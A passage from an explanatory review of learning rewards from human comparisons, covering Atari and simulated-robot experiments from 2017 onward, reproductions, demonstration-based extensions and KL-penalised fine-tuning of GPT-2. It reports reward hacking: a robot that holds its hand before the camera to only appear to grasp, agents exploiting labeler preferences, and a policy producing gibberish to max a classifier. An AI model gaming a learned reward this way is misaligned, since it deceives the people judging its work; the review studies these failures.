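The method had more trouble matching ordinary reinforcement learning in Atari games than with the simulated robots. People gave 5,500 labels per game, again in a single run, while the other results are averages over three runs. The paper introduces the Atari results with synthetic label counts of 350, 700 and 1,400. These were apparently copied from the robot experiments, since the paper's discussion of the games refers to 3,300 labels.

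The synthetic labels worked best in BeamRider, a shooting game, and in Pong. In both, 3,300 were enough to match or come close to training on the game's own score. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, a game about jumping on blocks to change their color, the agents eventually came near that level but learned more slowly.

In Space Invaders and Breakout the agents never reached it, but they still learned a good deal. The Space Invaders agent often passed the first level. The Breakout agent, which has to knock out bricks with a ball, scored 20 points, or 50 with enough labels.

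On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Often they did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels (3,300). Christiano and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the uneven pace of labeling, mistakes, and disagreements between contractors who labeled the same run.

Q\*bert was the clearest failure. The agent didn't learn to beat the first level with human labels, although synthetic labels eventually worked. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Q\*bert are confusing and hard to judge. If so, the problem was what the labelers could see, and more labels of the same kind might not have helped much.

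Enduro, a racing game, had the opposite result. An agent that acts at random rarely passes another car, so A2C learned little from either the true reward or the synthetic labels. Human labelers tended to favor any progress toward passing a car, which gave the agent something to learn from before it could pass one. The agent trained on their labels outperformed the one trained on the true reward. Here the shaping did come from the labelers, since their instructions mentioned only passing as many cars as possible and not getting passed. But A2C had done poorly on the true reward, and the results from human labels were comparable to those of DQN, an older algorithm that learned Enduro from the game's ordinary reward.

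OpenAI's announcement described the agents' performance as strong and "sometimes superhuman", but the paper compares them with other trained agents, not with human players. OpenAI also published recordings with a bar showing the predicted human approval at each moment, and concluded from them that the Seaquest agent had learned to value oxygen. The contractors had been told that running out of air was very bad. In the 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, which used a different setup, the agents never learned to surface.

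### Behaviors that had no reward function

The benchmark tasks are useful only for testing the method, since anyone who has the true reward can train on it directly. Christiano and colleagues therefore also trained agents to perform three behaviors for which they had no reward function, using the same settings as before.

The simulated robot Hopper learned from about 900 comparisons to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. The labeling took less than an hour, during which the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. In the Atari game Enduro, the agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, using about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. It did this for much of each episode, but changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

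The case for the method rests largely on these three behaviors, but the evidence for them is weaker than the benchmark results. The authors gave all the labels themselves, and they knew both the goal and how the reward model would use their answers. There was no true reward to measure, so they judged success by watching the agents, and they published videos so others could too. Viewers can confirm a backflip from a video, but not how often training would fail if repeated.

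Video can also mislead the labeler. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. After someone noticed this, the researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

### Attempts to reproduce the results

As a side project, Matthew Rahtz wrote his own version of the system and published the code. He used synthetic labels to train one agent to move a dot to the middle of a square and another to play Pong. Then he used his own comparisons to train an agent to stay level with other cars in Enduro, which took about two and a half hours. He spent the first hour labeling 500 pairs of clips from a random policy. The reward model then trained on those pairs for half an hour, and the policy trained for another hour while he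 continued to label. He had set a time limit on the game so that the weather, and therefore the background, wouldn't change.

Rahtz reached these results without several parts of the original method. He used one reward model instead of three, chose clips at random, asked for labels at a constant rate, and left out the L2 penalty and the assumption that 10% of answers are random. The basic method evidently doesn't depend on those parts, though they may still help on harder tasks.

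Rahtz observed that in Pong, the reward model seemed to give a small positive score whenever the agent hit the ball, although the oracle's labels depended only on points. Christiano and colleagues had proposed this kind of shaping as an explanation. In Enduro, his labels covered nearly every position a car could have on the track, so the reward model might have memorized them instead of generalizing. Rahtz suggested testing a much simpler model that looks up the most similar labeled clip.

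In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Rahtz reports that the project took eight months instead of the three he had expected, and cost about $850 in computing. Training failed for the first couple of months of testing because he had forgotten to normalize the images for the reward model. The model still predicted the labels well, so he didn't find the mistake until he looked closely at the individual rewards.

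Later he noticed that his code applied dropout differently to the two clips in a pair. When he corrected this, training stopped working, though the prediction accuracy looked the same. A reward model can therefore agree with its labels and still be useless for training. The opposite happened with Ibarz and colleagues' Enduro model, which worked despite fitting its labels badly.

When Rahtz repeated his simplest experiment, the dot in the square, with settings that had worked before, one of three runs succeeded. Each human result from 2017 comes from a single run, so those results show that the method can work but not how reliably. Differences between games are especially uncertain, because luck in a single run could account for some of them.

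Rapidata, a company that provides human labeling, also describes a reimplementation in *Landing the Lunar Lander with Human Feedback*. The task is to land a simulated spacecraft. Rapidata collected 500 labels before training and 200 more after every 500,000 steps, 4,300 in total over 10 million steps. This is a vendor's account of one task, so it adds little to Rahtz's more detailed record.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), a research group at Berkeley, got a less favorable result in *PEBBLE* when they rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, a newer algorithm of the same general type as TRPO and A2C. They tested it on a running cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, all simulated in the DeepMind Control Suite. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the method didn't match PPO trained on the true reward. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the tasks and the algorithm differ, but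 700 labels are evidently not enough for simulated robots in general.

### Reusing experience: PEBBLE

Lee and colleagues had built this version as a baseline for their own system, PEBBLE. They attributed the older method's need for many labels partly to its algorithms. An agent that discards its experience after each update needs a lot of new experience, and a person has to supervise the whole process. Algorithms that store experience and learn from it repeatedly need less, but each stored step has a score from an earlier version of the reward model. PEBBLE solves this by recomputing every stored score whenever the reward model changes. It learns from the stored experience using soft actor-critic (SAC).

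PEBBLE also changes what happens before the first label. A robot that moves at random mostly twitches or lies on the ground, and there is little to choose between two such clips. So PEBBLE first trains the robot to seek variety, without any human feedback. The reward for being in a state *s* is

*r* = log ‖*s* − *s*<sub>k</sub>‖

where *s*<sub>k</sub> is the *k*-th closest state among those the robot has already visited. The farther the robot gets from familiar states, the higher the reward. After 10,000 steps of this, labelers have more varied behavior to compare.

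With 1,400 synthetic labels, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC trained with the true reward on all three walking and running tasks. On the four-legged robot, recomputing the scores improved performance considerably, and the early exploration improved it further. Early exploration also helped the rebuilt 2017 method on two of the three tasks. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection.

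Lee and colleagues also repeated the backflip, training their Hopper with 50 human comparisons instead of the about 900 used in 2017. They used 200 to teach the four-legged robot to wave a front leg. A walker trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg, and 200 human comparisons were enough to train it to use both. The reduction for the backflip is impressive, but the demonstrations have the same weaknesses as those from 2017, because the authors did the labeling and the evidence is mainly videos.

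### Labelers who make mistakes: B-Pref

PEBBLE's benchmark experiments used a simulated labeler that never erred. Later that year, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests with imperfect simulated labelers. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another chooses at random with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model, so it errs most often on close pairs. Others skip pairs in which neither clip is any good, call close pairs a tie, or give more weight to the end of a clip.

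PEBBLE beat the reimplemented 2017 method on most of the tasks, especially those with robot arms. Ties and skipped pairs did little harm and sometimes helped, but both methods often performed poorly when labelers gave wrong answers. Results from a perfect oracle therefore probably overstate how well these methods would work with real labelers, who also make mistakes.

Lee and colleagues also tried a correction for wrong answers, crediting it to the 2017 study, and found that it barely helped. But they softened the stored answer from (1, 0) to (0.95, 0.05), whereas Christiano and colleagues had adjusted the model's prediction. In the previous section's example of a wrong answer, adjusting the prediction reduces the loss from 10.0 to 3.0, but softening the answer reduces it only to 9.5. B-Pref therefore doesn't show that the 2017 correction fails.

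The benchmark results cast doubt on the 2017 schedule of requesting more labels early in training. On most tasks, this schedule brought no large gain over a constant labeling rate, which fits Rahtz's experience.

### Label counts in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still evaluate new methods using fixed numbers of comparisons. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes 2,000 as the standard budget and uses it for tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. That is more than the 700 labels used in 2017, but the tasks are different, and the agent learns from existing recordings that were deliberately taken from low-quality exploration. The standard budget is mostly a convention for comparing methods, so it is weak evidence of how few comparisons would be enough.

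Far fewer comparisons are enough for easy tasks. *PB²* (2025) uses 4 to 20 comparisons to test agents that navigate a plane or a simple maze.

| Study | Year | Task | Comparisons | Labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Eight MuJoCo tasks | 700 | People |
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Hopper backflip | About 900 | The authors |
| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | 2021 | Cheetah, walker, four-legged robot | 400 to 1,400 | Program |
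| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | 2021 | Hopper backflip | 50 | The authors |
| Lee and colleagues (B-Pref) | 2021 | Walker, four-legged robot | 500 to 2,000 | Program |
| Lee and colleagues (B-Pref) | 2021 | Robot arm: pressing a button, sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 to 20,000 | Program |
| *PB²* | 2025 | Simple navigation | 4 to 20 | Program |
| *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* | 2026 | DeepMind Control Suite | 2,000 | Program |

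More labels don't always help much. *PAWS* (2026) reports that an older method, DPPO, had an average success rate across ten robot-arm tasks of 12.7% with 50 comparisons and 13.7% with 500. A shortage of labels was therefore not the main limit on its performance.

Another way to save labels is to reuse them. An earlier approach trained a reward model on about ten related tasks to help it adapt quickly to a new one, but it needed thousands of comparisons for each of those tasks and hundreds or thousands more for the new one. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) needs no human comparisons for the new task. The system learns from labeled tasks how preferred clips differ from rejected ones, in a form that doesn't depend on the robot. It then matches pairs of clips from the new task to similar labeled pairs and copies the labels, giving less weight to doubtful matches. In the paper's experiments,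 this did as well as or better than methods trained on real human feedback. People still have to label the first tasks, and the new task has to resemble them enough for the same preferences to apply.

### How far programs can stand in for people

As the table shows, most of these labels came from programs. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate robots, describes the same shift from human judges to learned or simulated ones.

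Some newer judges don't need access to the true reward. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, supplies the labels for robot-arm tasks. The pairwise methods tested in the paper have the model compare two single frames, then fit the reward with the Bradley-Terry formula, as in 2017. Single frames were a poor choice for the robots in 2017 because they required many more comparisons, but that matters less when no person has to make them.

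In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) still use human judges but change the question, asking them to sort single clips into classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The software draws one clip from each class, ranks them by predicted reward, and uses the average squared difference between rank and class as the loss. If three clips belong to classes 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67.

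Learning a reward from ratings in a few broad classes matched or beat comparison-based methods when the ratings were simulated. In a study with people on two robot tasks, it beat an earlier rating method, although participants differed a lot. Christiano and colleagues had preferred comparisons because people give inconsistent scores, but choosing among a few broad classes requires less precision than giving a numerical score.

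Two studies have directly tested whether results with synthetic labels predict results with human ones. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) crowdsourced human labels for a simulated robot that had to stand, walk and run. Synthetic labels were a good substitute only in some circumstances. Human and synthetic labels didn't have to agree closely for the resulting policies to perform similarly, but early in training the policies based on human labels did better.

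*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the same method on labels from a program and on labels from people, using seven sets of recorded robot behavior. The average score was 78.6 with the program's labels and 75.5 with the human labels. The scores differed by seven points or less on six of the sets, and the human labels did slightly better on two of those six. On the seventh, a two-legged walker, the score was 108.1 with the program's labels and 90.8 with the human labels.

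## Adding demonstrations where comparisons alone fail

The 2017 agents learned only from comparisons, so people could reward a behavior only after the agent had done it by chance. In some games, the agent almost never does anything worth rewarding. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an explorer has to climb ladders and jump over a skull to reach a key before earning any points, and an agent that acts at random dies long before it gets there. Two clips of its play both show the explorer achieving nothing, so the agent can't learn where to go from a person's choice between them.

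In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tried to solve both this problem and the slow rate at which comparisons provide information. A choice between two clips supplies at most one bit, so a labeler provides only a few hundred bits per hour. An expert playing the game chooses among 18 actions about 15 times a second. Each choice could supply up to 4.2 bits, although most are easy to predict from the one before. Ibarz and colleagues therefore had the agent imitate an expert first and then used comparisons to improve on the imitation.

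### The training protocol

The recordings came from Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. An expert game tester had played each game three to nine times, which amounts to between 12 and 84 minutes of play per game. Training then went as follows:

1. The policy trains on the recordings until it roughly imitates the expert.
2. The policy plays the game, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from this play.
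3. In some experiments, the software adds automatic labels that prefer the expert's clips to the agent's.
4. The reward model trains on all the labels.
5. The policy trains on the recordings again, this time with the reward model's score for each step.
6. The policy plays on and learns from the reward model's scores. The annotator compares clips of the new play, and the reward model trains on the enlarged set of labels. This step repeats 500 times.

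The learning algorithm, DQfD, is a version of DQN. For every action *a* in a situation *s*, DQN estimates the total future reward *Q*(*s*, *a*), and it usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It updates each estimate toward the reward just received plus the highest estimate for the next situation. This can cause errors when DQN learns from recordings of an expert, who tried only one action in each situation. The estimates for the other actions are arbitrary, and if one happens to be high, the error spreads to earlier situations.

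DQfD prevents this with an additional loss on the expert's steps:

loss = max<sub>a</sub> [*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *m*(*a*)] − *Q*(*s*, *a*<sub>E</sub>)

Here *a*<sub>E</sub> is the expert's action, and the margin *m*(*a*) is 0 for that action and 1 for any other. If the expert's action has an estimate of 2.0 and the best alternative has 1.5, the loss is (1.5 + 1) − 2.0 = 0.5. The loss is zero only when every alternative's estimate is at least 1 below that of the expert's action. The agent keeps the recordings in its memory permanently and continues to apply this loss to them, so it keeps learning to prefer the expert's actions.

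DQfD also learns repeatedly from the agent's own stored experience. Ibarz and colleagues stored this experience without rewards and used the current reward model to score each step whenever the agent learned from it. PEBBLE later used the same idea for simulated robots.

The software generated the automatic labels by pairing each of the 1,000 clips from step 2 with a random clip of the expert and marking the expert's clip as better. This added 1,000 labels without any work for the annotator. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that the method assumes human play is always preferable to the agent's. That assumption is reasonable early in training, although a random 1.7 seconds of expert play may show nothing useful.

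### What the demonstrations changed

Ibarz and colleagues tested six games from the 2017 study and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these are hard to explore. They left out Space Invaders because they had no recordings of it. Each game had four labeling schedules, totaling 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 labels. The synthetic oracle gave most of the labels, and the researchers ran each of these conditions three times for 50 million steps.

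With comparisons alone, the agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. On Hero, additional labels helped only when the agent also had demonstrations. On Q\*bert, the agent did better with demonstrations and 1,133 labels than with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. When each game's scores are scaled from random play to the best result in any condition, the worst game with demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons scored higher than the median game with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

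Using a fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, improved the results significantly, and using half worked about as well as using the full set.

The scores that Hester and colleagues published help explain these gains. They trained DQN on the true score without demonstrations, and it reached 0.1 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 154 on Private Eye. Since even the true score didn't help, comparisons probably failed on these two games mainly because of poor exploration. On Hero and Q\*bert, the same algorithm got more than 20,000 points from the true score without demonstrations. The learned reward must therefore have been a large part of the problem on those games, and the demonstrations partly made up for it.

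The next table shows average scores for agents that had demonstrations, automatic labels and 6,800 synthetic comparisons. The scores for imitation and for training on the true score come from Hester and colleagues, who used the same recorded demonstrations.

| Game | Expert's best game | Imitation only | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 19,844 | 366 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
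| Breakout | 79 | 4 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 803 | 135 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 5,903 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 576 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 0 | −20 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 43,048 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 99,450 | 5,134 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 101,120 | 196 | 500 | 12,400 |

The paper reports beating imitation in seven games in its abstract, but in eight, every game except Private Eye, in its results section. The smaller count probably refers to the smallest schedule, because the paper's discussion reports that about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation in seven games. In the table, the combined method outscores imitation in all nine games, but only because the scores include automatic labels. Without those labels, comparisons seriously damaged performance on Private Eye, where imitation is hard to beat even with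 access to the true score.

Automatic labels also helped on Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. In games where points are rare, most pairs of clips contain no points, and the oracle labels them ties. Automatic labels are never ties, which is probably why they were most useful in these games. They made no significant difference in most other games and hurt performance in Breakout. The best strategy in Breakout is to send the ball through a gap so that it bounces around behind the wall of bricks, and the expert never did this.

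### When the expert is the weaker player

In Enduro, demonstrations made the agent worse. The expert averaged 641 points. An agent trained on comparisons alone reached 1,600, while one trained with demonstrations and automatic labels reached 1,200. Additional comparisons improved the score only when the agent had no demonstrations, because demonstrations came with a permanent loss that pulled the agent toward the expert's worse driving.

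Rohin Shah, who summarized the paper in the *Alignment Newsletter*, was surprised that the method gave demonstrations priority, since people are presumably better at judging play than at playing. He suggested using demonstrations as much as possible but following the comparisons where the two conflict. Ibarz and colleagues had tried the simpler approach of phasing out the imitation loss during training, which raised scores on Enduro but lowered them on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

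The agents clearly beat the expert in Pong and Enduro, which the paper calls superhuman performance. The expert was one game tester, who lost or at best drew the recorded games of Pong. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Q\*bert and Seaquest, the agents scored far below the expert.

Imitation was also fragile. The researchers blanked out the on-screen score in both the recordings and the agent's view, and a slight misalignment between the two once reduced the agent's score to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. Adding noise and stronger regularization to make the agent more robust significantly hurt performance.

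In the paper's published NeurIPS (2018) reviews, one reviewer asked for an experiment testing whether people's labeling time would have been better used to record more demonstrations. The paper lacks that experiment. Its result with half of the recordings suggests that more play by the same expert would have added little. This doesn't settle the question, because those agents also had comparisons, and stronger or more varied players might have helped.

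### People compared with the synthetic oracle

Ibarz and colleagues also had contractors label clips for agents that used demonstrations but not automatic labels, on the schedules of 6,800 and 3,400 labels. The contractors' labels produced better agents than the oracle's only in Beamrider. They produced clearly worse agents in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and similar ones in most other games.

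An agent trained on human labels can score badly because the reward model doesn't fit the labels, the agent fails to maximize the learned reward, or the labelers make mistakes or want something other than points. To separate these causes, the researchers plotted the learned reward against the true score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. In most games, the reward model trained on synthetic labels tracked the score reasonably well, so the network could learn the goal from comparisons.

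To measure the effect of mistakes, they had the oracle give wrong answers at various rates. At the human error rate of 5% to 10%, performance fell little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. One likely reason is that informative comparisons are so rare in that game that a few wrong ones have a large effect. In Breakout and Pong, random mistakes don't explain why human labels did so much worse than the oracle's.

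The labelers' preferences explain more of the failures. In Breakout and Pong, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent learned to let the ball drop sometimes because play then restarted with an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, where dying costs no points, their penalty for deaths made the agent passive. Their preference for clips that seemed to show exploration created what the paper calls "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behavior.

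Differences between human labels and the game score don't always matter. In Q\*bert, human labels, unlike the oracle's, didn't capture whether the agent had covered one tile or two within a short clip. Over 1,000 steps, the reward models trained on human and oracle labels still both tracked the score well.

In 2017, labelers made Enduro learnable by rewarding progress toward passing a car, and similar labeling may explain the better result on Beamrider in 2018. The other 2018 results show that such help is unreliable, since labelers who reward a step toward the goal may teach the agent to repeat it forever. The evidence on individual games is limited, however, because the reward models trained on human labels came from a single run per game.

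Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the oracle often had to distinguish clips worth, say, 23 and 24 points, which a person could hardly do. It did in Enduro, but the agent learned to play well anyway. The oracle's main advantage seems to have been that it compared clips by exactly what the researchers measured.

### How much depended on the learning algorithm

Without demonstrations, the 2018 setup was close to the 2017 one but used DQN as the learning algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues compared results from the two setups, all obtained with synthetic labels. They call the 2017 setup's algorithm A3C, though Christiano and colleagues used A2C, a close relative.

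| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | A2C, 5,500 labels | A2C, 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

Changing the algorithm often mattered more than doubling the number of labels. The score on Enduro rose from zero to above the expert's, while the score on Beamrider fell by more than half. The 2018 version also dropped the ensemble and chose clips at random, but those changes are unlikely to explain such large gaps in both directions. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that reward learning works with two very different algorithms. The table also shows that a game's score is a poor guide to how many comparisons the game needs unless the algorithm stays the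 same. DQN even did better with fewer labels on Beamrider and Q\*bert, which suggests that chance played a part.

### Ranking the demonstrations instead

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) dealt with weak demonstrations in another way in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their system, T-REX, learns a reward model from ranked demonstrations instead of imitating them. It starts with 12 complete games ranked from worst to best and cuts them into thousands of pairs of shorter stretches. In each pair, the stretch from the higher-ranked game counts as better, and T-REX fits the reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. If the model learns what improves from the worst game to the best, it may also recognize play that is better than any of the 12 games.

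T-REX outperformed the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout, it scored 221 after learning from demonstrations that scored at most 32. Ranking 12 demonstrations takes at most 66 comparisons, and no one has to provide labels during training. The T-REX paper compares this with 3,400 labels for Ibarz and colleagues, but the scores it quotes for them come from the schedule that used 6,800 labels.

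The low count needs qualification because each comparison covers a whole game instead of 1.7 seconds, and in the main experiments the ranking came from the true score. The demonstrations came from agents at different stages of training on that score. When online workers ranked the demonstrations instead, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. In Enduro, the workers' rankings matched the true order in only 59% of pairs, and the agent scored almost nothing.

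T-REX also failed on the kind of game for which Ibarz and colleagues had needed demonstrations. It scored zero on Hero, and zero on Montezuma's Revenge when it learned from recordings of novice players. Its reward model can recognize progress, but the agent still has to discover how to make that progress. The agent got its highest score in the main experiments, more than 32,000 on Q\*bert, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in no demonstration. The learned reward tracked the true score poorly in that game, so this success was at least partly luck.

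### Demonstrations and comparisons since then

T-REX's method of fitting a reward to ranked demonstrations is still in use, for instance in *TROFI* (2025), which learns from stored data. Ibarz and colleagues trained on demonstrations first and refined with comparisons afterward. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, describe this as the current standard approach but argue that the second stage may lose information that only the demonstrations contain.

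Their alternative, LEOPARD, extends the idea of automatic labels. Throughout training, it ranks good demonstrations above everything the agent does and failed ones below, and it fits the reward model to these rankings and the ordinary comparisons together. On four simulated tasks, with 16 runs per condition, it beat the standard sequence by a considerable margin. However, programs supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons. No mixture of feedback was best on every task, and good demonstrations alone worked best on two. The tasks also don't show what would happen if the agent became better than its demonstrations, as in Enduro, because it would then be wrong to rank the demonstrations above everything the agent did.

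Demonstrations and comparisons also have separate roles in training language models. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) write in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* that developers typically use demonstrations to teach a model by imitation, then use comparisons or automatic checks to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Their method instead derives a reward from the demonstrations by learning to distinguish them from the model's answers.

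*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a version even closer to the automatic labels of 2018. In each round, the software marks the demonstration as preferred and the model's current output as rejected, then trains a reward model on these pairs. Ibarz and colleagues created such labels only once, from the agent's earliest play, when the expert was most likely to outperform the agent.

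## Moving the method to text with a pretrained language model

The 2018 Atari agents learned a sensible way to act from recordings of human play before anyone compared their clips. Far more human examples already existed for text. A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After this pretraining, it can continue almost any passage in fluent English, though not always in the way a user wants. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started with the version of OpenAI's GPT-2 that has 774 million parameters, or adjustable weights, and used comparisons to change what it wrote.

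### One score for a whole answer

A language model is already a policy. The observation is the prompt *x*, such as a news article, and each action is a token chosen from 50,257 possibilities. The environment only adds the token to the text. An episode is one complete answer *y*, with 24 tokens in the style tasks and up to 75 in the summarization tasks. The reward model takes the prompt and answer together and returns a single score, *r*(*x*, *y*).

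Here the reward model scores each answer as a whole, so it doesn't have to spread a human choice over many steps, as the 2017 model did with clips. The constant that comparisons leave undetermined also causes much less trouble, because it is added only once per answer, whatever the length, and the policy gains nothing by stalling or stopping early. The constant still mattered when Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation that lacked a period near its end, since this works as a penalty only if ordinary answers score higher. They had normalized the reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's answers, which put the average answer above −1.

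The reward model began as a copy of the same language model, with a new, randomly initialized final layer that produces one number instead of predicting a token. The rest of the network already responded to grammar, topic and tone, so it had to learn from the labels which of these mattered. The researchers went through the labels only once, to keep the network from memorizing them. They also tried to use one network as both policy and reward model, but couldn't make it work. The policy learned from two million answers and the reward model from at most 60,000 labels, so keeping the reward training in pace with the policy training took many passes through the labels, which led the network to memorize them.

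Labelers saw four answers to each prompt and picked the best. Reading an article takes time, and four answers make better use of that time than two. If *b* is the chosen answer, the loss for one comparison is

loss = −ln [exp(*r*<sub>b</sub>) / (exp(*r*<sub>0</sub>) + exp(*r*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(*r*<sub>2</sub>) + exp(*r*<sub>3</sub>))]

The paper's formula lacks the minus sign, and minimizing it as printed would train the network to give the chosen answers low scores. With the minus sign restored and two answers instead of four, it is the Bradley-Terry loss of 2017. If the chosen answer scores 1 and the others score 0, the predicted probability of the choice is 2.72/5.72, or 0.475, and the loss is 0.74. A model that scores all four equally has a loss of 1.39.

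An earlier version had asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the policy changed. Ratings also made quality checks easier to fool. If most ratings were a few values, such as 7 and 8, a careless labeler could pass with a simple strategy.

### The penalty for leaving the language model behind

A policy that only maximizes *r* has no reason to keep writing English. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained it on a modified reward,

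*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln [π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*)]

where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the current policy writes *y*, ρ(*y*|*x*) is the probability under the original language model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has made an answer ten times as likely as it was, that answer costs 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from ρ, measured in nats.

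During training, the penalty applies to every token, but the score is added only at the last token. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of the code released with the paper, gives an example of three tokens whose log probabilities have changed by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64, with a final score of 0.4. With β at 0.15, the rewards for the three tokens are about 0.05, 0.01 and 0.30.

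The best possible policy under this reward has a simple form. For one prompt, the quantity to maximize is the average of *R* over the policy's answers:

*J*(π) = Σ<sub>y</sub> π(*y*) [*r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/ρ(*y*))]

Since *r* equals β ln exp(*r*/β), both terms fit under one logarithm:

*J*(π) = −β Σ<sub>y</sub> π(*y*) ln [π(*y*) / (ρ(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β))]

Now let *Z* be the sum of ρ(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all answers, and define

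π\*(*y*) = ρ(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π\* gives the result that *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) derives in the same way:

*J*(π) = β ln *Z* − β KL(π, π\*)

*Z* does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the optimum. π\* multiplies each of the original model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

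Suppose GPT-2 can answer a prompt in only three ways, and the reward model badly overrates the third:

| Answer | Score *r* | Original probability ρ | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentence | 0 | 0.700 | 0.457 | 0.211 | 0.004 |
| Cheerful sentence | 1 | 0.299 | 0.530 | 0.667 | 0.091 |
| Gibberish | 3 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.122 | 0.905 |

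At β = 1, the cheerful sentence has a weight of 0.299 × 2.72 = 0.813, or 53% of the total of 1.533. The gibberish stays rare because GPT-2 almost never wrote it. At β = 0.25, the gibberish's higher score outweighs its rarity, and the policy writes little else. With no penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer.

In the experiment without a penalty, the reward came from a classifier that estimated whether text was positive. The policy answered every prompt shown in the paper with the same string, which includes the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, made the output more varied, but it was still gibberish. Both policies had an average score of about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability, according to the classifier, that the text was positive.

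The classifier was plainly wrong about this text, but a better one would have solved only part of the problem. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximizing even a perfect reward without a penalty leaves a language model producing only the highest-scoring text, or a few tied ones. They interpret training with the penalty as an update of beliefs, with ρ as the starting belief and exp(*r*/β) as the evidence. They concede that a summarizer may need only one best summary per article, though even then the full distribution shows how certain the model is.

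The same objective is still in use. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same optimum for training on human preferences and on automatic checks of correctness, which differ only in where *r* comes from. It is less clear whether the explicit penalty improves results. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which the penalty, compared with stopping training early, raised the learned reward at a given KL divergence but not the true reward.

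In practice the policy only approaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated π\* for the sentiment classifier by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by exp(*r*/β). After the usual two million continuations, their trained policies still scored well below π\*, though longer training closed most of the gap. They also found that runs with the same β ended at quite different distances from the original model, so for the style tasks they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence, 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. Ten nats over 24 tokens is still a large change, since the policy's typical continuation is about 22,000 times as likely as it was under GPT-2.

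### Two tasks about style
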